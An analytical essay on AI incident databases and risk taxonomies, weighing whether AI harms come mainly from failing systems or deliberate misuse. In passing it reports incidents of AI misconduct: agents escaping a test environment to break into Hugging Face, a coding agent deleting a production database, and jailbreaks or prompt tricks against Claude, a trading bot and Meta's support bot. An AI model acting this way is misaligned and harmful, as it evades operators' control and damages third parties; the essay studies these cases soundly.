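# What AI incident databases and risk taxonomies show about failure and misuse

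## The claim that AI harms come from systems that do not work

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist, a chatbot inventing a court case, or a scammer using a cloned voice to trick a parent out of their savings. Since about 2018, several public projects have collected such events, mostly from the news, and others have sorted them by cause. Three projects come up most often. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive maintained by human editors. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an AI Risk Repository, which includes an Incident Tracker. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically finds and classifies events in the news.

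These collections are relevant to a disagreement about what causes AI harms. The failure thesis is that present harms come mainly from systems that do not work as claimed. Its opponents think the systems mostly work and that the harm comes from how people use them. The disagreement matters for policy because testing and recalls can address a defective product but do little about a fraudster whose tools work.

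### What Raji and colleagues argue

The main source for this claim is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, I. Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst. They begin by observing that deployed AI systems often do not work. Developers build them carelessly, institutions use them where they are unsuitable, and vendors oversell them. Yet scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to go straight to the ethics of deployment, assuming that the product works and has benefits to weigh against its risks.

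Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants from video of their faces. A regulator might ask whether the scores disadvantage some group, or whether the applicants consented. But if the scores bear no relation to how well anyone does the job, the software is worthless even if it treats every group equally and all the applicants consent, and people still lose jobs for no reason. Critics of AI can forget to check whether a product works as easily as salespeople do. Karpf, in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, warns that asking "what if this works as intended?" can descend into "criti-hype", criticism that takes the seller's claims at face value. He thinks it is often a huge stretch to assume that the technology will work as intended.

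Raji and colleagues also have a practical reason for asking first whether a system works. If the complaint is that a product is defective, regulators and courts can apply consumer protection, product liability and fraud law without first agreeing on what ethical AI would be.

To map the ways systems go wrong, the four authors reviewed 283 publicly reported incidents and drew up a taxonomy with four classes:

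- **Impossible tasks.** Some tasks are impossible in concept, such as reading criminality off a face, because nothing in the data connects to the thing the system claims to predict. Others are impossible in practice. Predictive policing would need accurate records of where crimes happen, and police have records only of the crimes that came to their notice.
- **Engineering failures.** These are faults in a model's design or implementation, or missing safety features. A later example comes from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a list of new AIID records: a delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass.
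- **Failures after deployment.** The system meets conditions it cannot handle, people interact with it in ways nobody planned for, or someone attacks it. In another case on Atherton's list, a user of the social network X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.
- **Communication failures.** The vendor fakes, overstates or misdescribes what the product can do. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, mention a sepsis-prediction algorithm that had significantly higher error rates in hospital use than advertised. A spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could have tailored the model to their own practice.

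The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which governments commissioned, reprints the scheme in a chapter on malfunctions and applies it to general-purpose AI. There it emphasises misleading advertising and buyers who misunderstand what a product can do.

This evidence does not establish what share of AI harms come from systems that do not work. Raji and colleagues analysed their cases to describe the harms of different kinds of functional failure, so their taxonomy has no place for a system that worked perfectly while hurting someone. The 283 cases show that failures are numerous and varied, but not that they outnumber other harms. Raji and colleagues themselves write "often", which is weaker than the "mainly" of the failure thesis. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite selection. It covers about 200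 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024, all chosen as cases of misuse in order to classify misuse tactics, so its sample is not evidence that all AI harm is misuse.

### The rival view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing claim in *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*, a WIRED essay from December 2024. They wrote that AI risks in 2025 would arise from misuse, as they had until then. Both are skeptical of the technology, and they also wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise. But they use "misuse" broadly, to include unintentional misuse such as lawyers relying on a chatbot and filing citations it has made up. Raji and colleagues would call an invented citation a failure of the product, so the same case can be used as evidence for both claims.

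The journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that it is fun to say AI is fake, but the evidence is mounting that it is "real and dangerous". Gary Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this is a false dichotomy and that skeptics spend much of their time documenting risks. Marcus is right about the dichotomy, since a system can be dangerous because it is unreliable, which is roughly what the failure thesis claims.

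*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures for the opposing view. It covers 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar archive, all involving generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers tagged each incident with every cause that seemed to apply. The team started with the taxonomy of Raji and colleagues but added categories, because that taxonomy dealt specifically with engineering failures and many of the incidents arose from use. Malicious use was the most common single cause, with 198 incidents, about 40 percent. Hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, accounted for 56. All development and evaluation faults, including hallucination, totaled 118.

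That is evidence against the failure thesis, but only for generative AI. Li and colleagues cite a study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, which found that most harms were not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI having made deepfakes easy to produce. Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. Raji and colleagues published in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, so the failure thesis could have been true of the AI in use then even if it is false now.

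### Whether the system worked, and whether anyone meant harm

Much of this argument confuses whether a system did what its makers built or sold it to do with whether anyone intended harm, though answering one question does not answer the other.

System failure is harm that occurs because an AI system did not do what it was built or sold to do. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, which usually works as intended. These two categories leave out many harms, particularly those that a system causes to third parties while doing exactly what its buyers paid for.

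*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides AI harms mainly by intent. Intentional harms include harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harms include AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", which comes from putting a system into a particular setting. The division is helpful, but an attack usually succeeds because the system has a weakness, so some failures are classed as intentional harm. Four AIID records from 2026 show that whether harm was intended and whether the system failed are separate questions.

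The simplest case is *Incident 1532* (2026) in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Judy Skene, an 86-year-old retired pharmacist in Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement with what was reportedly a deepfake video of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, promoting a cryptocurrency investment. Scammers later persuaded her to cash in her retirement funds, mortgage her condo and take an advance on a credit card. She lost nearly $1 million. This is misuse, because the video generator worked and the people using it meant to steal from her. But the AIID also lists Facebook's advertising system among the systems implicated, and if that system was supposed to keep out fraudulent advertisements, it failed. Whether "the system" worked therefore depends on which system the coder has in mind.

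*Incident 1544* (2026) in the AI Incident Database describes a failure that involved no malice. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded road. The company told regulators that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The flood swept it into a nearby waterway. According to The Washington Times (2026), which drew on the US road safety regulator's report, the road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour and the car should have come to a full stop. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because the car had detected the danger, the fault lay in its response, which Raji and colleagues would presumably classify as an engineering failure.

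Fuel pricing is harder to classify. In June 2026 drivers in California sued the makers of Kalibrate, a program that sets pump prices, along with a number of petrol retailers. The plaintiffs call the software the "central nervous system" of a conspiracy to end price competition, according to Associated Press reporter R.J. Rico (2026). They also allege that Kalibrate promised stations they could avoid competing with their neighbours and charge more if they handed over their pricing decisions and sensitive data, The Trucker reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1559* (2026) puts the alleged price increase at up to 30 cents a gallon where many stations used the program. A court may reject these allegations, but if they are true, the software worked as sold and the failure thesis does not cover the case. Intent is also hard to code. The retailers wanted higher margins, which meant drivers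 paying more, and one coder could call that harm intentional while another could call it a side effect of seeking profit. Coders who use MIT's taxonomy of causes have to make this kind of choice because its labels record intent.

Hackers reportedly took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the email addresses on them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* lists the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora among the reported targets. A support bot has to verify who is asking before it hands over an account, so this one failed, and the hackers deliberately exploited the failure. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry, *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), attributes the incident to a malfunction in the bot's security logic. Raji and colleagues would also count it as a failure, because their taxonomy includes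 systems that fail under attack. CSET would classify it as intentional harm, and both classifications would be correct.

Classifying such cases by the attacker alone can obscure the developer's responsibility. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, which discusses user error more generally, argues that talk of misuse can shift blame to users for faults that companies designed in, such as a confident tone in a system prone to making things up. This objection applies less to the Carney scammers, who would have done much the same with a better video generator.

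### What a tally would have to show

The main system failed in two of the four records. Somebody intended harm in two, or in three if the fuel retailers count. The Meta case belongs to both groups, so the shares of incidents involving failure and malice can add up to more than 100%. A finding that most incidents are unintentional therefore does not support the claim that AI harms come from systems that do not work, since a working system can do harm that nobody wanted. A finding that most incidents are malicious does not refute the claim either, because some of those incidents will also have involved a broken product.

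To support the thesis, a tally would have to record separately whether each system worked and whether anyone meant harm, and show failure in more than half of the cases. The support would be stronger if failures remained the majority after every exploited failure, like the Meta bot, was counted as misuse instead. Otherwise, defenders of the thesis could still make the weaker claim that most harms require a failure at some point. The tally would count against the thesis if most harm came from systems performing as built, whether for a scammer or a paying business.

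Whether something causes "most harm" also depends on how harm is measured. Skene's lost savings, a flooded, empty robotaxi, and several years of allegedly inflated petrol prices across California each take up one record. Counting records therefore hides differences in how much money was lost or how many people were hurt.

The findings depend as much on which incidents are recorded as on how they are coded. Atherton, who edits the AIID, warns that the groupings in his roundup do not measure how often harms occur. Of the 25 new records he lists under political influence operations, 14 concern Kosovo, largely because he searched for earlier cases there. Richards and colleagues add that the press favours surprising or controversial events, and that nearly all the reports in the archive are in English. Some of the bias probably makes the failure thesis look weaker than it is. Li and colleagues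 suspect that deepfake impersonations are over-reported because they are sensational and easy to grasp, while companies have little reason to publicise faults in design and development. A hiring tool that rejects good applicants may never make the news, so a modest majority of misuse cases in news-based data would not refute the thesis.

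## The AI Incident Database and the studies built on it

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the AIID with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. It opened to the public in November 2020. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it, with McGregor as executive director. He modelled the database on aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong in each accident so that the rest of the industry can avoid repeating it. Richards and colleagues point out that the AIID inherited aviation's emphasis on technical failure, and its About page still gives the "unforeseen and often dangerous failures" of intelligent systems as the reason for the project. Despite this emphasis, its recent records include more cases of deliberate deception than of malfunction.

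The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." that involves an AI system. The definition doesn't require a malfunction, so it covers deepfake scams as well as car crashes. Contributors don't have to prove the harm. They need only a "plausible argument" that it occurred, so many incident titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly". Zachary Arnold of CSET contributed to the first version of the definition, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022).

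### From news report to incident ID

A record begins when somebody fills in a public web form, usually to submit a news article, but sometimes a legal filing, academic paper or social media post. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most contributors happen to come across an article and send it in. Some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to cover foreign news. An editor then decides whether the article describes a distinct event that meets the definition. If the archive already covers the event, the editor attaches the article to the existing record, and if not, opens a new incident ID. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the archive in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident.

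Very few people contribute most of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its leaderboard credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, anonymous contributors with 156, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, with 93. Mengesha and colleagues count 1,460 incidents in the whole archive. Their figure for anonymous submissions, 934, matches the leaderboard's, so the two counts probably date from about the same time. If so, Atherton contributed roughly six in ten of all the incidents, and his choices about what to search for can change the totals.

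Editors record who developed the system, who deployed it and who suffered harm, but these fields do not separate misuse from failure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that in one case, the AIID lists hackers who exploited a Meta AI system as deployers alongside Meta. Outside groups have contributed taxonomies that sort the records further. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), a study of more than 750 incidents, reviews two of these taxonomies.

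Researchers who apply a taxonomy to the archive still work mostly from press reports, which seldom explain what happened inside a system. The AIID's team hoped that developers would supply this information by submitting responses, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 percent of new incidents had one after the project began collecting them in 2023. They contrast this with Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae worked from regulators' investigation reports and identified 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational or cultural, whereas a coder with only a news story would probably have recorded one or two.

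### What the totals count

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute (2026), gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that the number grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024.

The size of the rise from 2024 to 2025 is uncertain because counts for 2024 differ. Stanford gave 233 incidents, while The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) gave 265 in July 2025. Stanford's figure may be an early count, since editors keep adding old events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that past years' figures change as a result. The 2025 total is 55 percent higher than 233 but only 37 percent higher than 265.

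Incident IDs are an even worse guide to timing, because they follow the order in which editors process cases. The batch Atherton compiled between May and July 2026, for example, includes an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021. Atherton lists 101 new IDs for August to October 2025, and the next three quarterly batches contained 108, 109 and 148. By mid-November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1828, 210 IDs after the end of the May to July batch. In that incident, AI agents operated by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff.

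Even a complete, correctly dated list of events would not show whether AI systems were failing more often. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix up how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. Their example is conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Extrapolating from OpenAI's figures, they estimate that the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated failure rate fell from about 60 percent to a third. The number of matching AIID records rose from two to twelve over the same period.

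In the same example, the number of harms per record varies widely. The two records from 2024 each describe one suicide. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to read the archive, and it estimated that the twelve records from 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them in two of those records.

### Two batches from 2026

Atherton sorts each batch of new IDs by theme. Regrouping his themes by the main cause of the harm gives a rough tally for the 109 IDs he lists for February to April 2026 and the 148 for May to July.

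| | February–April | May–July | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly deliberate | 22 scams + 16 political + 11 sexual imagery + 5 cyber misuse = 54 | 27 scams + 25 political + 12 sexual imagery = 64 | 118 (46%) |
| Mainly failure | 10 formal records + 7 physical systems + 7 AI agents = 24 | 19 formal records + 18 physical systems = 37 | 61 (24%) |
| Mixed | 12 privacy and likeness + 9 chatbots + 7 public sector + 3 gambling and profiling = 31 | 12 privacy and likeness + 11 chatbots + 11 agents and cyber + 8 public sector + 5 economic = 47 | 78 (30%) |
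| Total | 109 | 148 | 257 |

"Formal records" refers to errors such as invented citations in court filings, policy papers and journalism. "Physical systems" are mostly vehicles and robots. In the first batch, Atherton separated ordinary malfunctions of AI agents, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's production database, from adversarial uses, such as a jailbreak of Claude that reportedly helped someone steal Mexican government data. In the second batch, he put both kinds in one category, so that category counts as mixed.

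Records of deliberate harm outnumber records of failure by almost two to one. Failures would make up a majority of the 257 records only if at least 68 of the 78 mixed records were failures. That is unlikely, because many of the privacy records involve people who used someone else's face or voice without permission.

The grouping is rough because Atherton's categories follow the subject of a story more than its cause. Two of the "political" records are chatbot errors. In one, Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of graves after a strike on an Iranian school as showing an unrelated disaster. In the other, Grok reportedly classified a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake. Atherton's category of credibility failures, meanwhile, includes a case of alleged misuse, in which a Florida woman reportedly went to jail after her ex-boyfriend submitted a text-message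 screenshot he had allegedly fabricated with AI.

The chatbot category is even harder to sort into failure or misuse. It includes cases of delusion and self-harm, but four consecutive records concern people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT about shootings, stabbings or the disposal of bodies. Those people intended harm or had already done it. Whether ChatGPT also failed depends on what it told them and on whether one thinks its makers promised that it would refuse such questions.

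The size of the failure group also depends on how misuse is defined. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's broad definition, most of the 29 formal-records cases would count as misuse, which might leave little more than 32 cases in the failure group.

### What the editor looks for

Atherton's warning that his groupings do not show how often incidents occur applies beyond the Kosovo records, because in the spring he ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe.

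At least 25 of the 257 records concern places he was searching. Fifteen are from Kosovo, in the May–July batch. The other ten, in the February–April batch, are nine scams from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria and a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles that reportedly promoted a Bulgarian political party. All 25 fall in the mainly deliberate group. Removing them cuts that group to 93 of 232, or 40 percent, and raises the failure group's share to 26 percent, so deliberate harm still leads but by a smaller margin.

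This correction is one-sided, however, because Atherton's research also adds failures in clusters. He mentions autonomous vehicles as another concentration in the second batch. Eight of the eleven IDs from 1537 to 1547 concern robotaxis, including one about a San Francisco collision in February 2025. Physical-system records rose from 7 to 18 between the two batches, and some of that increase must reflect which incidents he was working through at the time.

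Atherton defends these searches on the grounds that they recover real incidents. The scams often depend on someone local people trust. In Albania, for example, a Facebook video reportedly used the likenesses of an emergency physician, Skënder Brataj, and a journalist, Blendi Fevziu, to sell a "miracle" cream. A story like that may never reach the English-language press. Leaving it out would not make the archive neutral, because the remaining records would reflect what English-speaking journalists had noticed.

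He is right that the cases belong in the archive, but they cannot show what share of harm in Kosovo or Albania comes from misuse, because that would require an equally determined search for failures. Fact-checkers look for false claims and doctored images, so their sites will contain many deepfakes and very few faulty benefits systems. A search of court judgments or government audits in the same countries might have produced a quite different cluster.

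### Two studies that seem to disagree

Li and colleagues' study of generative AI depends less on one editor's habits because it combines the AIID with AIAAIC, a separate archive of AI incidents and controversies. The researchers left out the OECD's monitor because an automated process compiles it. After practising together on a tenth of the cases, two of them coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

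They grouped the causes of the 499 incidents by the stage at which each arose:

- **Use:** 301 incidents
- **Development and evaluation:** 118
- **Design:** 112
- **Release:** 9

These figures add up to 540 because an incident could have causes at several stages. When a lawyer filed citations that a chatbot had invented, for instance, the coders recorded both hallucination and "improper use", since the lawyer had not checked the output. Li and colleagues consider both necessary to the harm. Subtracting the use-related incidents from 499 therefore does not give the number of failures.

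"Use-related" also covers much more than malicious use. Of the 301 incidents, 198 involved someone using AI to harm others. Eighty involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating or publishers replacing human illustrators, and 23 involved improper use. In seven, it was unclear whether anyone had used generative AI. Some incidents had more than one of these codes. Citing all 301 as misuse therefore includes about 100 in which the coders found no malice. Other accounts of the AIID are just as loose. Booth counts "chatbot-induced delusions" alongside deepfake scams as incidents arising from use, and Our World in Data describes the archive as a record of "ethical misuse", giving fatal accidents as an example.

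The incidents outside the use category are not all failures either. In 86 of the 112 design cases, the problem was how developers had collected or used data, often without consent. A model trained on scraped photographs may still work well. A generous count of failures would include all 118 development incidents, the 25 involving poor training data and the 9 release problems. If none of these overlap, the total is 152, or 30 percent of the sample, compared with 40 percent for malicious use. The reported generative AI incidents therefore give the failure thesis little support, although malicious use doesn't account for a majority of them either.

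Velázquez and colleagues used language models to label what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. They found that most harms across all kinds of AI were non-malicious, which does not necessarily mean that the systems failed. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common cause, but about 60 percent of their incidents had no malicious-use code, so most of those were non-malicious as well. The two findings are therefore compatible, though the samples may differ in how much malice they contain.

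Studies disagree about who AI incidents harm. Velázquez and colleagues found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system, whereas Li and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority harmed people who had not used it. Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference between generative AI and older systems. A fake video can hurt the person it depicts, or anyone who believes it, even if neither has used the tool that made it. They cite Hutiri and colleagues, who similarly found that most harms from speech generators fell on people other than the user.

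The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in their coding schemes and in whether people or language models applied the labels. A better test would have the same coders apply one scheme to incidents involving both generative and older AI.

Some of the pattern does appear within Li and colleagues' data, where the method is constant. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to people using the system, while malicious or unwelcome use was the most frequent cause of harm to everyone else. Hallucination was also prevalent among systems that produce text, which made up 219 of the 499 cases, and malicious use was the most common cause for every other kind of output. A study that covered only chatbots and their users would probably find much more support for the failure thesis than one that covered video generators.

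Some of the malicious cases may also have involved a failure that the coders could not see. They recorded failed safety guardrails in only 13 incidents and weakness against adversarial prompts in 19. The low numbers make sense for sexual deepfakes, since every "nudification" tool that Li and colleagues could identify ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can run without the developer's safeguards. But news stories often do not name the tool. If a scammer had used prompts to get around a commercial video generator's restrictions, the coders would have had no way to know.

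## The MIT taxonomy of causes applied to real incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the whole AIID under one coding scheme, covering both generative and older AI. The risk and cause labels come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that MIT researchers and colleagues elsewhere built from documents about AI risk.

### What the Repository counts

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for existing taxonomies of AI risks for *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) and copied each risk into a database, with quotations and page numbers. The first version contained about 770 risks from 43 documents, and a later edition of the paper covers 1,612 from 65. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine more documents brought the total above 1,700 in December 2025.

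The Repository lists risks that someone has written about, whether or not they have ever happened. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as unemployment and the concentration of power, make up 19 percent of the risks in the 1,612-risk edition but less than 2 percent of the incidents in the Tracker's data from June 2026. The December additions to the Repository included Li and colleagues' study of real incidents, but the Repository collects categories of risk without counting the incidents in each, so its percentages still don't measure how often harms occur.

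Slattery and colleagues sort the risks in two ways. The Domain Taxonomy groups them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The Causal Taxonomy gives each risk three labels:

- **Entity.** "Human" means that a decision or action by people causes the risk, and "AI" that a decision or action by an AI system does. "Other" covers different or ambiguous causes.
- **Intent.** "Intentional" means that the risk is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and "unintentional" that the outcome is unexpected. "Other" means that the source does not make the intent clear.
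- **Timing.** The risk arises before deployment, after it, or at a time the source does not specify.

In the edition with 1,612 risks, 41 percent list AI as the cause, 39 percent list humans and 20 percent are labeled "other". For intent, 35 percent are unintentional, 34 percent intentional and 31 percent "other". The coders recorded each risk as its source presented it, so the near tie in intent means that people who write about AI risk describe accidents and deliberate harm about equally often, but it doesn't show which happens more.

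None of the three labels shows whether the system worked. The definitions on the AI Incident Database site list poor choices of training data as a human cause, so a badly built product can count as "human". They list "generating harmful content" as an AI cause, which could include a video generator that made the fake its user wanted.

### How the Tracker labels an incident

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool he developed to apply these labels to the AIID while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He told Booth that the archive lumps together technologies as different as driverless cars and chatbots, which makes patterns very hard to see. In its original form, the tool handled each incident ID as follows:

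1. It sent all the reports on the incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic.
2. The model summarised the incident, identified the types of harm reported, and chose a domain, a subdomain and the three causal labels.
3. A second request asked the model to rate the severity of each type of harm. This request left out the commentary in the original reports, because Mylius had found that it contributed to misclassifications.
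4. The tool stored the results with a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating, which depended on whether the reports contained enough information.

The model has to assign each incident to one category in each taxonomy. The hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot could reasonably go under malicious actors, privacy and security, or system failures, but it counts toward only one of those totals.

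The AIID site displays these labels for 988 incidents. That is slightly more than the archive held in March 2025, so the labels probably date from that spring. The entity label is "AI" for 699 incidents, "human" for 281 and "other" for 8. The intent label is "unintentional" for 560, "intentional" for 416 and "other" for 12.

At least 127 of the 699 records with the entity label "AI" are also labelled "intentional", because there are 416 intentional records and only 289 records with a different entity label. The label "AI" therefore does not simply mean that the system failed. Although the 699 records make up 71 percent of the total, that share does not on its own show that AI harms come mainly from AI going wrong.

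Records labeled both "AI" and "unintentional" would match the failure thesis more closely. The published totals imply that there are between 271 and 560 of them, or 27 to 57 percent of the archive. That range is too wide to show whether they are a majority, and some of these records will involve working systems with unwelcome side effects.

"Intentional" is also broader than "malicious", because the definition requires only that somebody pursued a goal and could expect the outcome. The malicious actors domain contains 283 records, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional records belong to other domains. The price increases that drivers attribute to Kalibrate's software would count as intentional even if no retailer meant to harm drivers.

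### The growing share of malicious use

Malicious actors have a much clearer lead in later data from the Tracker. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports the number of incidents in each domain in an export dated 10 June 2026.

| Domain | Share of risks in documents (Slattery and colleagues) | Earlier labels (AI Incident Database) | June 2026 export (Giudici and colleagues) |
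|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 16% | 283 (29%) | 567 (38%) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 261 (26%) | 314 (21%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 219 (22%) | 243 (16%) |
| Misinformation | 4% | 109 (11%) | 196 (13%) |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 76 (8%) | 112 (7%) |
| Human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental | 26% | 40 (4%) | 66 (4%) |
| Total | 1,612 risks | 988 incidents | 1,498 incidents |

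The number of records classified under malicious actors doubled between the two sets of labels, while the number under failures rose by a fifth. New incidents may not explain all of this change, because the Tracker's team relabelled the whole archive with a revised tool in June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker, 2025).

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an undated dashboard covering roughly 1,200 incidents, classified 51 percent of them as intentional. The Initiative now gives the share as "about half". The overview attributed 35 percent of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57 percent of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious actors domain, 329 were in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. That subdomain also covers plagiarism and humiliating or sexual imagery, so 329 is not a count of financial crimes.

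The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by humans. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

The failure thesis may therefore have become less true since 2021, but the number of failures can grow even as their share falls. The AIID's editorial choices also affect the trend, as the searches in south-eastern Europe showed.

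### What the failures domain leaves out

In the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, the risks people write about are more varied than the incidents on record. The domain makes up 26 percent of all risks in the Repository, including 9 percent for lack of capability or robustness, 7 percent for AI that pursues its own goals and 4 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities. Among real incidents, 253 of the domain's 261 records in the earlier labels come under lack of capability or robustness, which means almost all of them involve unreliable AI.

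The domain still undercounts system failures, because many belong elsewhere in the taxonomy. The main misinformation subdomain covers systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread false information, so a chatbot's invented court case would fit there. The discrimination category includes systems that are less accurate for some groups than for others.

A more generous count adds all 196 records in the misinformation domain to the 314 failures in the June 2026 export, for a total of 510, or 34 percent. Adding all 243 discrimination and toxicity records brings it to 753, just over half. In the earlier set of 988, the same steps give 37 and then 60 percent.

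The last step counts too many incidents as failures, because the discrimination and toxicity domain includes toxic content that a system may have produced exactly as its user asked, and bias that someone may have built in on purpose. The count also leaves out some failures, including security weaknesses and safeguards that malicious users got around. In the Tracker's data, failures are a majority only if nearly every biased, toxic or false output counts as a malfunction.

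In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating went beyond the limits of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident shows a different problem with the categories. The agents were capable and acted against their operators' wishes, which is neither incompetence nor misuse by a person.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as a developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. In the MIT scheme, the case fits most naturally under the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That would put it in the failures domain, alongside the delivery robot that hit a bus shelter. The entity label would be "AI", but the intent label depends on whose goal the coder considers, because the agents were pursuing a goal and OpenAI did not expect the result.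 The OECD monitor's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-generated entry, leaves the question of intent open by calling the event "a direct misuse and malfunction of AI".

The agents did not do what OpenAI wanted, so on a literal reading the break-in is a system failure. But the usual reason for believing the failure thesis is that AI can do less than its sellers promise, and this case does not support that. Counting it as another "failure" would hide the difference. Only eight records in the domain fall outside lack of capability or robustness, so the distinction hardly affects the earlier totals, but it could matter if more agents behave this way.

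### Severity

The Tracker's severity ratings could in principle show whether failures, though rarer than misuse, do more damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, from physical injury to privacy infringement, and five severity levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that type. Each rating applies to a single incident, so the scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

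The MIT team's dashboard has a preset chart of intent for incidents that caused severe or catastrophic physical harm, but the team's written findings do not break severity down by intent. Giudici and colleagues compare severity across types of harm. One of their scores is higher for types of harm with more severe ratings. Among direct harms, malicious content scores highest, at 0.359, and environmental harm lowest, at 0.250. Most ratings are low even for common harms. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have the lowest positive rating and ten have the highest.

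Their main index ranks environmental harm first because almost no incident caused any. The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels, and Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and it is 0.461 for environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* dashboard showed only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

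Neither measure shows whether the harm was intended. "Malicious content" is a type of harm, and a chatbot can produce abusive text without anyone wanting it to. The choice of thresholds also matters. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* presents a scale for an expert survey, adapted partly from Mylius's scale. It classes a loss of $10,000 to $1 million as "minor", the second-lowest level, so the nearly $1 million that Judy Skene lost to the Carney scam would count as minor.

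### How accurate the labels are

In April 2025 Mylius reported from spot checks that about 20 percent of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, in some cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. He probably used a scale of 0 to 10, since the June 2025 update replaced that scale with one of 1 to 5. A two-point error is more serious on the shorter scale. The 20 percent figure covers only severity, not the intent or domain labels.

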